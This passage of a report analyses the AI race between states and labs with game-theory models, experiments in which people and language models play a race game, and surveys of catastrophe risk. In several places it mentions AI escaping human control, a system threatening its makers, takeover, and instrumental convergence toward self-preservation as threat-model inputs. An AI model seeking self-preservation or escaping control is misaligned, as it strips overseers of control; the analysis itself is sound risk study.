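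Distrust alone probably doesn't explain so much Unsafe play at 90% risk. To justify playing Unsafe, someone choosing between the two simplest strategies would have needed to be at least 97% sure that the rival would always play Unsafe. A few well-timed Unsafe moves could be sensible, but a player who won after choosing Unsafe 56% of the time faced a 50% chance of losing everything. Many participants may have cared more about being ahead than about the risk, or found the risk hard to calculate.

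Participants responded most clearly to what their rival had just done. In a simple version of the analysis, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of a player choosing Unsafe in the next round by about 2.3, enough to raise a 50% chance to 70%. In another analysis that allowed each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, the link was less than half as strong and just short of statistical significance, so some of it may reflect habits that a pair had settled into.

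The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It comes from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned in advance. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often mainly after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, and this result was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. In the simplest version, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. They may have got ahead because they already preferred Unsafe.

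Fernández Domingos and Han asked participants about their beliefs only after the race, in an open question about whether they had expected their competitor to choose Safe or Unsafe more often. We therefore can't tell whether someone who copied an Unsafe move had lost trust in the competitor or wanted to punish it. This is the problem Manski identified with inferring beliefs from behavior. If participants had estimated the probability that their competitor would choose Unsafe before each round, the researchers could have distinguished the two explanations.

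The danger in this game also differs from the catastrophe in most race models because it falls only on the winner, and a player can avoid it by staying Safe or by losing. In the simple two-sided race, a side that pauses can't escape a catastrophe if the other side continues. The experiment is a better model of a company that risks its own business by cutting corners than of a race that could kill everyone.

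### Language models in the same race

Researchers could use language models to run thousands of these races cheaply if the models behaved like people. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven models play the same game and compared the first five rounds with the human data. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

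GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54%, but it didn't play like people. Pham and colleagues grouped the races into eleven common patterns of moves, all of which appeared among the human players. About half of GPT-5.4-nano's races fitted none of these patterns, and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. A researcher who used a single model in place of people would miss most of the variety among human players, including the unusual ones who might start or stop a race.

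When Pham and colleagues' instructions to a model described the company's executive as very willing to take risks rather than very cautious, Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A researcher could therefore get almost any result by changing the description. Among people, measured willingness to take risks made almost no difference.

Some language models may not follow the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Newer and larger models probably track the game better, but a model that calculated perfectly would be a worse stand-in for people who make mistakes.

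### From paid players to governments

Leaders in a real race might act on their beliefs more or less consistently than students and online participants do. Leaders have advisers and months to think, while participants in the AI race experiment had at most two minutes for each decision and played for a £2 prize. Expertise may help, as it seems to have helped large electricity companies in Texas, but those companies bid repeatedly, and no government has practised deciding whether to pause an AI race.

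Leaders also decide in groups. Suppose all five members of a council hold beliefs that favour a pause, and each votes for one 75% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority will vote to pause 90% of the time. But the group would be no more reliable than one person if the same pressure, such as a rival's sudden breakthrough, pushed all five towards racing.

One study described by Schotter and Trevino is closer to a survey of officials, because its participants came from a panel of American adults rather than a classroom. They reported the inflation they expected and later chose between investments whose returns depended on inflation. Their choices were broadly consistent with their forecasts, and those who changed their forecasts tended to change their investments to match. These results give some support to surveys of beliefs about facts, such as the chance of a catastrophe,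 but less to surveys of trust, because inflation doesn't respond to what an investor decides.

Race simulations come closer to the real decisions. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about the future of AI, participants act as governments and companies. Players in such an exercise can negotiate, spy and break agreements, which the students choosing between Green and Red could not do. But the players know that no real catastrophe will follow, and the organisers decide what each move leads to, so a simulation that ends in a race may reflect the organisers' assumptions as much as the players' beliefs. Before every major decision, the organisers could ask each team how much it trusts the others and how great it thinks the danger is, and keep the answers from the other teams. They could then check how often experienced officials do what their answers imply.

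## Policy conclusions with measured catastrophe risk

If leaders act on the beliefs they report, a modeller can put their estimates of the danger into the model of a two-sided race and see which policies would change their choices. Published estimates run from almost zero to 99%, and the two ends of that range imply opposite policies. The advice also depends on how bad a side thinks catastrophe would be compared with how good it would be to win (D), which surveys seldom measure.

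### Probability and severity

The table gives the critical trust, which is the lowest chance of the rival pausing at which a side should pause too. "Race" means that racing is best whatever the rival does. The median catastrophe risk in surveys of AI researchers is often 5%, and a recent model of a moratorium uses 15%. The 33% is American national security practitioners' median estimate of the chance that AI escapes human control, which is a broader outcome than catastrophe.

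| Catastrophe probability | D = 1 | D = 9 | D = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Race | Race | 0.19 |
| 15% | Race | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| 33% | Race | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Critical risk | 50% | 10% | 1% |

With D = 9, raising the catastrophe risk p from 5% to 15% turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but a side should pause only if it thinks its rival will probably pause too. At 33%, it should pause even if it thinks the rival is three times as likely to race as to pause. A side with D = 1 would race at all three risk levels, while one with D = 99 would need little trust in its rival to pause at any of them.

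Critical trust equals 1 divided by the product of D and the odds of catastrophe. Multiplying D by 11 therefore has the same effect as multiplying the odds by 11, so measuring D carefully matters as much as measuring p carefully. The practitioners' answers about acceptable risk ranged from below 1% to 20% or more. If they were all assuming that China would hold back too, their answers imply values of D from above 99 down to 4 or less.

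### The lab leaders' own figures

The forum author who presented the two-sided race used this arithmetic in August 2026 to argue that people should stop calling the AI race a prisoner's dilemma. A commentator had claimed that an agreement to stop would be feasible only if the chance of disaster were well above 50%. The author replied that this is true only if catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. If catastrophe is nine times as bad (D = 9), which the author considers a conservative figure, a 10% chance is enough. The author concluded from the lab leaders' own statements about the danger that a deal with China is possible in principle, leaving aside the politics.

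The conclusion holds best for Amodei, whose risk estimate of 25% gives a critical trust of 0.33 at D = 9. Musk's range of 10% to 20% gives values from 1 down to 0.44, so at 10% he would have to be certain that his rivals would stop. Altman and Hassabis have said only that the risk is above zero, and no conclusion follows from that without a value for D. The heads of American companies would also not be the parties to a treaty with China, and nobody has published the two presidents' estimates.

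Readers of the post mostly challenged D. One pointed out that winning could be as good as catastrophe would be bad, if the winner could use the universe's resources. The reader added that a leader might see fast progress as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. Less extreme hopes also matter, such as the ten-year increase in life expectancy that forecasters associate with rapid progress in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. If safe AI brought each side a shared benefit as large as the value of winning, the critical risk at D = 9 would rise from 10% to 18%.

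Another reader proposed a game in which disaster follows if anyone builds the technology, so neither side ever gains by racing. The author replied that this requires a catastrophe probability of 100%, but added that if the loser's AI could also cause a disaster, pausing could be best across a range of high probabilities, whatever the rival does.

Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that companies may be racing to build AI against their own interests, or only because they distrust each other. Their racing doesn't show that the prize is valuable, just as cities competing to pull wooden horses through their gates wouldn't show that the horses contain treasure.

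Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman had reached the same view of the game in *The Manhattan Trap* without using anyone's probability estimates. People who want to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this and argue that the dangers of racing follow from it. A system that could defeat every army would give rivals a reason to attack before it was finished, threaten its makers if it escaped their control, and let the few people who commanded it override their own democracy.

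The argument applies only to people who share the assumption, and Katzke and Futerman say that most American politicians want a general technological lead rather than a race to superintelligence. For those who do share it, separate dangers add to the total risk. An official with D = 9 who puts loss of control at 5% would race. If the official also sees an independent 6% chance that racing starts an equally terrible war, p rises to about 11% and the official would prefer a joint pause. Katzke and Futerman write that their analysis holds even if states prefer mutual restraint only mildly. Mutual restraint is still an equilibrium in that case, but this official would need a trust of 0.93 before pausing.

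### What AI researchers say

Many modellers and campaigners take their probabilities from one survey, conducted in autumn 2023 and reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The 2,778 respondents, 15% of those invited, had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Three randomly chosen groups each answered a different question about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

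| How likely is it that... | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause this outcome | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, because the first is one form of the second, yet the median estimate for it was higher. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on the wording.

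The choice between median and mean matters just as much. At D = 9, the race is a prisoner's dilemma with the median of 5% and a stag hunt with the mean of 16.2%. Both are reasonable summaries, and the mean is higher because a minority of respondents gave very large numbers.

Another question comes closer to what a race model needs. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers which pace of global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, assuming that any change affected all projects equally. That assumption removes the fear of falling behind. Even so, only about 35% preferred slower progress, while 38% preferred faster progress and 27% chose the current speed.

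Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two camps. One regards AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, and the other expects advanced AI to develop drives of its own. Although 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% thought that such risks were generally overstated. These answers don't give a value for p, because the survey measured agreement with statements rather than probabilities. Field does cite estimates from two researchers at the extremes. Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero.

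Researchers' views may have changed since 2023. Katja Grace's team ran its survey again in 2024, but AI Impacts still described the results as "coming soon" in its *FAQ* in October 2025. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard University gave a median answer of 40–60% to a version of Grace's first question. People who choose to attend an event on existential risk are likely to worry about it, and the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question. At D = 9, a probability of 50% lowers the critical trust to 0.11.

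Even a perfect survey of researchers would be a doubtful guide to what states would choose. Between 41% and 51% of the researchers, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similar. Only 26% of the American security practitioners gave a 10% chance to a much smaller catastrophe, though their question covered only the period up to 2050. A modeller who used researchers as proxies for officials would therefore probably overstate how many officials would prefer a joint pause. Researchers also have no special knowledge of how likely a race is to start a war, and their values may imply a different D. Their estimates better indicate what officials would hear if they asked researchers for advice.

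### Four strategic worlds

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Edward Roussel and colleagues, models two states using a probability of catastrophe based on such surveys. Each state either races or pauses temporarily for safety. If both pause, one still eventually builds superintelligence, and does so safely. A state that races is more likely to build it first, but has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does.

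A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. C is the harm a catastrophe does to each state, and it has much the same role as D. The leader's chance of winning also depends on the size of its lead and on how uncertain the technology is. The table applies the model's formulas to a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) with low technological uncertainty. In the last column, the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice.

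| World | What happens | Evenly matched states | One clear leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Does not occur | C from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

The simple race has no equivalent of Safe Harmony, because a side that expects its rival to race should always race too. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses while an equally capable rival races still comes first 18% of the time, and its AI is then safe. A unilateral pause therefore cuts the total danger from 15% to about 12%, and is worthwhile if C is large enough.

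The 15% estimate has a weak basis. Roussel and colleagues cite a typical median of 5% for extinction, the 38% to 51% of researchers who see at least a 10% chance of disaster, and an older survey's estimate of a 31% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. They call 15% an evidence-based estimate of the risk of catastrophe in a broader sense. But the 38% to 51% is a share of researchers rather than a chance of disaster, and no calculation derives 15% from the three figures. The estimate happens to be close to the means in Grace's survey.

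The number that sets the danger also sets how much speed a racing state gains, so changing it changes both. To isolate the effect of beliefs, the next table varies only the danger and keeps the speed advantage fixed for two evenly matched states.

| Danger if a racing state wins | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.8 | 32 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
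| 33% | 0.2 | 2.5 |

Two states with C = 5 are in Preemption if they estimate the danger at 5%, in Trust at 15% and in Safe Harmony at 33%. So the model can support a race, a negotiated pause or a pause without negotiation, depending on which survey result the modeller picks.

Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs about C to future work, but argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They point to open letters, opinion polls, and the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in 2023. These could equally reflect a higher perceived probability. But in Grace's survey, the share of researchers giving at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes at first fell, from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023.

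### The risk that a choice adds

A forecast of catastrophe such as "5% by 2050" needs two corrections before it can serve as p, one upward and one downward. The upward correction is needed because the forecast includes futures in which nobody builds advanced AI. If an official thinks racing has a 50% chance of producing advanced AI by 2050, and that a disaster could not happen without it, the 5% forecast implies a 10% chance of disaster in a race that succeeds. For the same reason, Gan (2026) argues in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the probability in a model of full-speed development should be higher than unconditional estimates.

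The other correction lowers the figure, because some danger would remain after both sides paused. Terrorists could misuse existing AI, or a third country could carry on. If the remaining danger is p₀ and the danger when one side races is p₁, a side that expects its rival to pause should pause when (p₁ − p₀) × D is at least 1 − p₁. If half of the official's 10% would remain anyway, D would have to be at least 18, rather than 9, for the official to prefer a joint pause.

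The closest published measurement comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. In May and June 2026, its panel of AI experts gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. Catastrophe here means AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. In the last column, rapid progress stands for a race and slow progress for a joint pause.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Added risk | D needed to prefer a joint pause |
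|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.92 points | 108 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 4 points | 24 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 8 points | 11 |

A leader with D = 20 should prefer a joint pause if they care about the whole century, but should race if they care only about the years to 2050. The comparison is rough because progress could be slow for reasons other than a pause, and because the gap between two medians is not the same as the median of the experts' individual gaps. The definition of catastrophe also excludes an AI takeover that kills few people.

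Looser definitions of catastrophe produce much higher probabilities. The same experts gave a 62% chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. A modeller who entered 62% with D = 9 would find that a trust of 0.07 is enough for a pause, but hardly anyone would think such an event is nine times as bad as winning is good. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a similarly low threshold of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Its 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks had a more than 10% chance of reaching that threshold by 2030 under business as usual, but only five did if governments and companies took practical precautions. A race model requires comparing forecasts with and without a policy, and a survey could do this for a pause.

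If the rival is going to race anyway, a side that races adds only the extra danger from a second racer. With D = 9 and a danger of 15% from one racer, pausing alone is worthwhile only if a second racer would raise the danger to at least 24%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives reasons why a second racer might add that much. Competition could weaken safety work, push states to automate decisions about nuclear weapons, and leave each state unsure who is ahead. Rendall et al. want the United States to improve AI safety both alone and with other countries.

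To an individual company, joining the race can seem to add no risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Musk joined because he believed the race would happen even without him. Someone who is sure of that, and thinks one more racer doesn't increase the danger, should race however high they estimate the risk of catastrophe to be.

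### The least worried player

A typical estimate also does not show that some people would race alone. About 45% of researchers in Grace's survey gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similar outcome. If two leaders held the views of randomly chosen researchers, and both had D = 9, the chance that both would prefer a joint pause would be about 20%, and with five developers it would be 2%.

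Even groups that have studied AI risk closely can disagree widely about it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all experts in the field, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly forecasters with excellent records, gave 0.12%. If two rivals with D = 9 hold these values of p, the sceptic races whatever the other side does, and the concerned side races in reply. A modeller who gave both rivals the average of 10% would find a stag hunt and recommend building trust, which would achieve nothing.

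### Moratoriums

The less worried side therefore determines how strict a moratorium has to be. Under the inspection treaty described earlier, a side with D = 9 that puts the danger at 15% is in a stag hunt even without inspectors. One that puts it at 5% will consider pausing only if inspectors have at least a 53% chance of catching a lone racer in time. The sceptic at 0.12% would require a 99% chance. A treaty designed around the median of a survey would be too weak for the party most likely to break it.

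Campaigners for a moratorium often quote the share of researchers who see at least a 10% chance of disaster. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts it at 38% and notes that the question assumed somebody would build AI that outperforms humans at every task. The figure is good evidence that many experts take the danger seriously. But the other 62% gave lower numbers, and at D = 9 most of them would not want a joint pause.

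In Gan's model, restraint by a single company reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than a rule that slows every company. Three laboratories compete for a commercial prize and share the risk, which is 75% at full speed in the main case, taken from an AI Futures Project scenario. If one laboratory slowed almost to a halt, its rivals would slow down only partly and the risk would fall to 57%. A rule that held all three to the same slow pace would cut it to 6%. The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so Gan expects it not to slow the race.

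### Liability

In the simple race, a law that made developers pay for the disasters they cause would give each side a reason to pause even if its rival kept racing, because a side that paused would owe no damages. Fear of catastrophe can't provide that reason. For example, when D = 9 and p = 5%, racing is best whatever the rival does. If the side whose AI caused a catastrophe also had to pay damages of 20, on the scale where winning is worth 1, the race would become a stag hunt with a critical trust of 0.47.

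This works only if the developer believes the risk is substantial. A sceptic who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.12% expects to pay 0.024 on average, against a gain of 0.99 from racing alone. Compulsory insurance would help, because the premium would depend on the insurer's estimate of the risk, not the developer's. An insurer that put the probability at 5% would charge at least 1, more than the sceptic stands to gain. But insurance could not compensate anyone after human extinction, and Anthropic has told its investors that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

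Gan's results suggest that liability matters relatively more when the risk of catastrophe is lower. Each of the three laboratories counts only a third of the damage that its own research could do to the industry's future profits. If each had to count all of it, as full liability to the others would require, the risk would fall from 75% to 33%. In a second version that starts at 25%, it would fall to about 8%. Competition for the prize explains about 65% of the excess risk in the first version but only 44% in the second. The model can't reproduce the racing speed that Gan assumes when the risk is below about 12%, so it offers no guidance to anyone who accepts the researchers' medians of 5% to 10%.

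### Safety research and information about risk

Safety research that lowers the danger can also remove the reason to pause. Suppose two sides with D = 9 put the danger at 15% and each has a trust of 0.7. Both pause, so there is no catastrophe. If research then cuts the danger to 8%, both race, and their shared risk rises from zero to 8%. Stafford and colleagues found this effect when a technology became slightly safer. With a trust of 0.5, the two sides would already have been racing, and the same research would cut their risk from 15% to 8%.

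Laboratories that are already racing may offset part of the gain from safety research by speeding up. In Gan's main case, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the laboratories kept their pace. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66%. The research is still worth doing, but a government that funds it should expect a smaller reduction in risk than technical estimates imply unless it also limits the laboratories' speed.

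Information about the danger can also raise or lower the risk, depending on what it reveals. Suppose the same two sides face a 15% danger, and a programme of tests is equally likely to show that the true danger is 25% or 5%. If each side's trust is 0.5, both race before the tests and face a 15% risk. After the tests, they pause if the danger is 25%, because the critical trust at that level is 0.33, and race if it is 5%, so their average risk falls to 2.5%. If each side's trust is 0.7, both pause before the tests, and testing raises their average risk from zero to 2.5%. This increase is not necessarily a reason to avoid testing, since the benefits of AI that the simple race model leaves out may justify a 5% danger.

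The news also has to reach the less worried side, since both sides will race as long as one of them still puts the danger at 5%. Field found that the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with safety research ideas. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek similar means, such as self-preservation. Teaching these ideas might therefore raise the lowest estimates. But people may also study them because they are already worried, and a survey taken at one moment can't distinguish the two explanations.

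## Policy conclusions with measured expectations of rivals

Two sides can agree about the danger, both prefer a joint pause, and still race because each is wrong about what the other believes. Suppose A and B both put the probability of catastrophe at 0.2 and both have D = 9, but each thinks the other puts it at 0.05. A side that put it at 0.05 would race whatever its rival did, so each expects the other to race and races in response. Each gets −1.8, although a joint pause would give each 0 and is an equilibrium given their actual estimates.

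A researcher who asked each side only what it expects the other to do would find no mistake, because each expects the other to race and is right. The mistake is in a second-order belief, so the researcher has to ask each side how likely it thinks the *other* side considers a catastrophe. Experience doesn't correct this belief, because a rival that put the probability at 0.05 would also race.

Privately correcting one side's belief about the other would not fix the problem. If an envoy tells A that B's estimate is really 0.2, A still knows that B thinks A is at 0.05 and will therefore race. Telling B separately doesn't help either, unless each side also learns that the other knows, so the correction has to be public or at least shared. This is one way to read the conclusion of RAND's first model, that incentives will favour acceleration until coordination is "grounded in a common knowledge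 of the global risks". Even then, each side should pause only if its trust is at least 0.44.

A Cold War precedent is *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (Plous, 1985), which surveyed the United States Senate and a group of stand-ins for the Soviet elite. It argued that the nuclear arms race was not a prisoner's dilemma but a "perceptual dilemma", in which both sides most want mutual disarmament but each thinks the other most wants to arm alone. The evidence is limited because the Soviet respondents were proxies and the senators had reason to say that they preferred peace.

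Nobody seems to have published even that much for AI. *Surveying the Experts*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, comes close in form. In December 2025 it asked 79 former US officials and China specialists how China views the United States, and none thought China sees the United States as a close partner. Their answers are second-order beliefs, but they concern the US-China relationship as a whole, and there are no Chinese answers to compare them with. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* leaves second-order beliefs out of its model but conjectures that they would affect whether a moratorium is rational.

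### When one side trusts more than the other

In the earlier example, both sides know that they agree on 0.2, but A's trust is 0.6 and B's is 0.3. A pauses and gets −2.6, while B races and gets −1.0. No pure equilibrium describes this outcome. In the mixed equilibrium, exactly one side pauses about half the time, but this requires both sides to have a trust of 0.44.

The danger is still 20%, the same as if both sides had raced. A model that gave both sides the average of the two answers would wrongly forecast a joint pause, because the average trust is 0.45, just above the critical level.

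The same two beliefs can lead to a race or a pause, depending on which side first learns what the other is doing. If A first discovers that B is racing, A starts again and both race. If B first discovers that A has stopped, and expects it to stay stopped, B does better by stopping too.

### A race that ends when somebody stops

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study how such news affects a race in *Racing to Ruin*. Two firms advance their technology at the same steady speed until each chooses to stop, and a firm that stops can't restart. (In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms can change speed whenever they like.) A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is advancing, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike, at a rate that depends on the leader's level of technology. Once both have stopped, the risk of disaster ends and they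 keep earning from what they have built.

To work out how far the firms will go, Fudenberg and Koh imagine a firm that always believes its rival is about to stop. At every moment, this firm compares the rate at which its profits would grow if it continued alone with the hazard rate of a disaster. It overestimates its profit growth because the rival keeps pace and reduces those profits. It stops only when even this overestimated growth rate no longer exceeds the hazard rate.

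They prove that real firms never go past that point, provided that each sees at once when the other stops and that both firms' rationality is common knowledge. The proof works backwards from the decision of the second firm to stop. If its rival stops at that point, a firm is in exactly the situation the mistaken firm imagined, so it stops too. Each firm therefore knows that the other will follow if it stops there, and neither has a reason to carry on. There is also a lower limit, the point at which a monopolist would stop.

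Competition can lead firms with no false beliefs to continue for as long as the mistaken firm would. In one example, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5, its rival's progress lowers it at 0.25, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. The upper and lower limits then coincide, and the firms stop after 2.3 units of time, when the hazard reaches 0.5. By then the chance that a disaster has happened is 53%. If the two firms could bind themselves to a common stopping date, they would choose 0.56 units, and the chance would be 12%.

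Fudenberg and Koh then assume that a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. A firm that stops first now loses ground until its rival notices, and the danger continues in the meantime. In their main example the hazard is constant at 1, high enough that both firms would stop immediately if they could observe each other without delay. If the average delay is longer than 15 units of time, there is also an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. With shorter delays, every equilibrium in this example ends with both firms stopping. They may still go on too long, because each would rather stop second, but the expected overrun shrinks towards zero as detection gets faster.

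### The chance that a rival never stops

The last step is to let each firm doubt the other, by allowing for some probability that its rival is a type that never stops, whatever it sees. Fudenberg and Koh define "trust" as the probability that the rival is *not* of this type. If trust instead means the probability that a rival will pause, their number is an upper limit on it, because a rational rival may also keep racing.

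In the same example, measured in multiples of a firm's current profit, stopping together is worth 10 and racing forever is worth 1.18. Stopping alone, against a rival that never stops, is worth 0.74. Their formulas give three zones of trust, whose borders move with the speed of detection:

| Average delay before a stop is noticed | Low trust: both always race | Middle: both may stop at once, or both may race | High trust: stopping first beats racing forever |
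|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | Below 7% | 7% to 26% | Above 26% |
| 2 | Below 9% | 9% to 17% | Above 17% |
| 1 | Below 11% | None | Above 11% |
| 0.5 | Below 8% | None | Above 8% |

With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both firms are in fact rational. With high trust, the chance that two rational firms race forever has an upper limit, which is about 4% at a delay of 2 and a trust of 50%.

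The table also shows that better monitoring can undermine an arrangement to stop. If two firms whose trust is 10% have arranged to stop now, each can keep to the arrangement, or race on and stop only when it has proof that the other has stopped. At a delay of 2, stopping is worth 1.67 on average and waiting for proof is worth 1.60, so the arrangement can hold. If better monitoring cuts the delay to 1, proof comes sooner and waiting is worth 1.75. Both firms then prefer to wait, so neither stops.

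Faster detection begins to help only when the delay falls below about 0.83. At a delay of 0.5, a firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow quickly, which makes stopping worth 1.29, compared with 1.18 for racing forever. The guarantee is weak at this level of trust, because the probability that two rational firms still race forever can be as high as 59%. If trust is below about 5%, no speed of detection is enough.

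These percentages are low because the example makes a safe joint stop much better than racing, so they aren't suitable targets for a real treaty. The direction of the effect is more general. Fast detection makes it safer to go first, and it reduces what a side loses by letting the other go first.

*Racing to Ruin* is still an equilibrium model. Each firm correctly predicts how a rational rival would behave, and both know that they start with the same level of trust in each other. But that starting trust is an input that a survey could supply. The question would be something like, "If your company stopped and could prove it, how likely is it that your rival would carry on regardless?" The answer would cover both irrational rivals and those that carry on for sensible reasons because they put the danger near zero.

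A pause in AI development would be easier to undo than a stop is in this model. Fudenberg and Koh point out that if firms could restart, the upper limit would no longer hold. The threat of restarting might support an earlier stop or prolong the race.

### Five policies and the beliefs they depend on

| Policy | Belief it has to change | What researchers have measured | Does the measured belief reverse the equilibrium advice? |
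|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | That the rival will comply, and that inspectors would catch it if it didn't | How useful officials think international coordination is | Rarely, but a treaty may need to be stronger or shorter |
| Disclosing capabilities | How far ahead or behind the rival is | The American public's view | Yes, if a leader underestimates its lead |
| Public commitments | How the rival would respond to a pause | Nothing | Yes, if a pause would change the rival's conduct enough |
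| Export controls | How quickly the rival could catch up, and what the country imposing them wants | Nothing among officials | Yes, if the controls cost more trust than they gain time |
| Threatened sabotage | That the rival would attack, and would succeed | Whether officials expect AI to raise the risk of escalation | Yes, if the other side doubts the threat |

### Verification

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives the most detailed equilibrium analysis of inspections. In its model, a leading country and a follower six months behind agree to pause. In the main example, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it secretly advances and nobody responds in time, 1.0 if both race or it is caught in time, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. Cheating therefore has no higher expected payoff than complying once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32%.

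That chance gets harder to maintain because computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating later could catch up faster. It would need 12 months if it began at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it began after one year and 5.7 months if it began after two. Inspectors therefore have to work faster, but each country will pay for inspections only up to the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. By Gan's calculation, the cost of adequate inspections reaches that limit after 18.9 months, and no later agreement is worth its cost to both countries.

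But Gan notes that mutual racing remains an equilibrium throughout, so trust still matters. With the same payoffs and the most intensive inspections that both countries would pay for, the follower should comply at the start only if its trust is at least 0.36. This threshold rises to 0.60 after 12 months and 0.92 after 18. An equilibrium analyst would say that the pause can last a year and a half. But if a survey found that the follower's trust was 0.6 and it stayed there, the pause would last a year, and if its trust was 0.3, the pause wouldn't start.

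Officials' beliefs about the inspectors matter just as much. Suppose the true chance of catching a cheat is 49%, but an official thinks it is 30%. The official then expects 2.54 from cheating and 2.5 from complying, so the treaty fails even though its inspectors are good enough. Some American practitioners have reason for such doubts. Several of those surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues wrote that their government had no independent way to verify what AI systems do, even systems it was about to use itself. Nobody asked them to estimate the chance of catching a foreign government's secret project.

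A demonstration might change that belief faster than an argument would. Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* proposes that the US government help to build a fully verifiable data centre and fund research on verification. It also recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor other countries' computing power unilaterally. A working data centre that both sides could inspect would show each of them what inspectors can detect. Washington would learn more about China from secret monitoring, but such monitoring can't deter a Chinese official who doesn't know how good it is.

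### Disclosing capabilities

Armstrong and colleagues make the equilibrium case against openness, but the teams in their model always know the true odds of every capability a rival might have, so disclosure never corrects a general misjudgment of rivals.

When the model uses measured beliefs, publishing teams' true capabilities can reduce the chance of disaster. In the version where all teams see each other's capabilities and winning is all that matters (e = 1), the leader's safety level equals its lead. Suppose the true lead is 0.6 but both teams think it is 0.2. The leader takes precautions of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Publishing the true figures would cut it to 40%. If both teams overestimated the lead, publishing the true figures would give them a reason to take fewer precautions.

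So the advice depends on whether the leader overestimates or underestimates its lead. If DeepSeek's founder is right about the size of the American lead, a US government that believed Anthropic's lower figure would be hurrying for no reason. Beliefs about capability should be among the easiest to measure, because researchers can compare them with how actual models perform, but the published surveys cover the public rather than officials.

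Disclosure of this kind would not help the two sides described at the start of this section. They may know each other's capabilities exactly, but each misjudges how frightened the other is.

### Public commitments

A promise to pause is easy to make, but a rival can respond to a commitment that a country carries out in public. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) base much of their case in *Against racing to AGI* on this point. They think a country that races may convince its opponent that racing is necessary, or that mutual restraint is hopeless, and so cause the race it feared. They also think that holding back makes an opponent substantially less likely to race.

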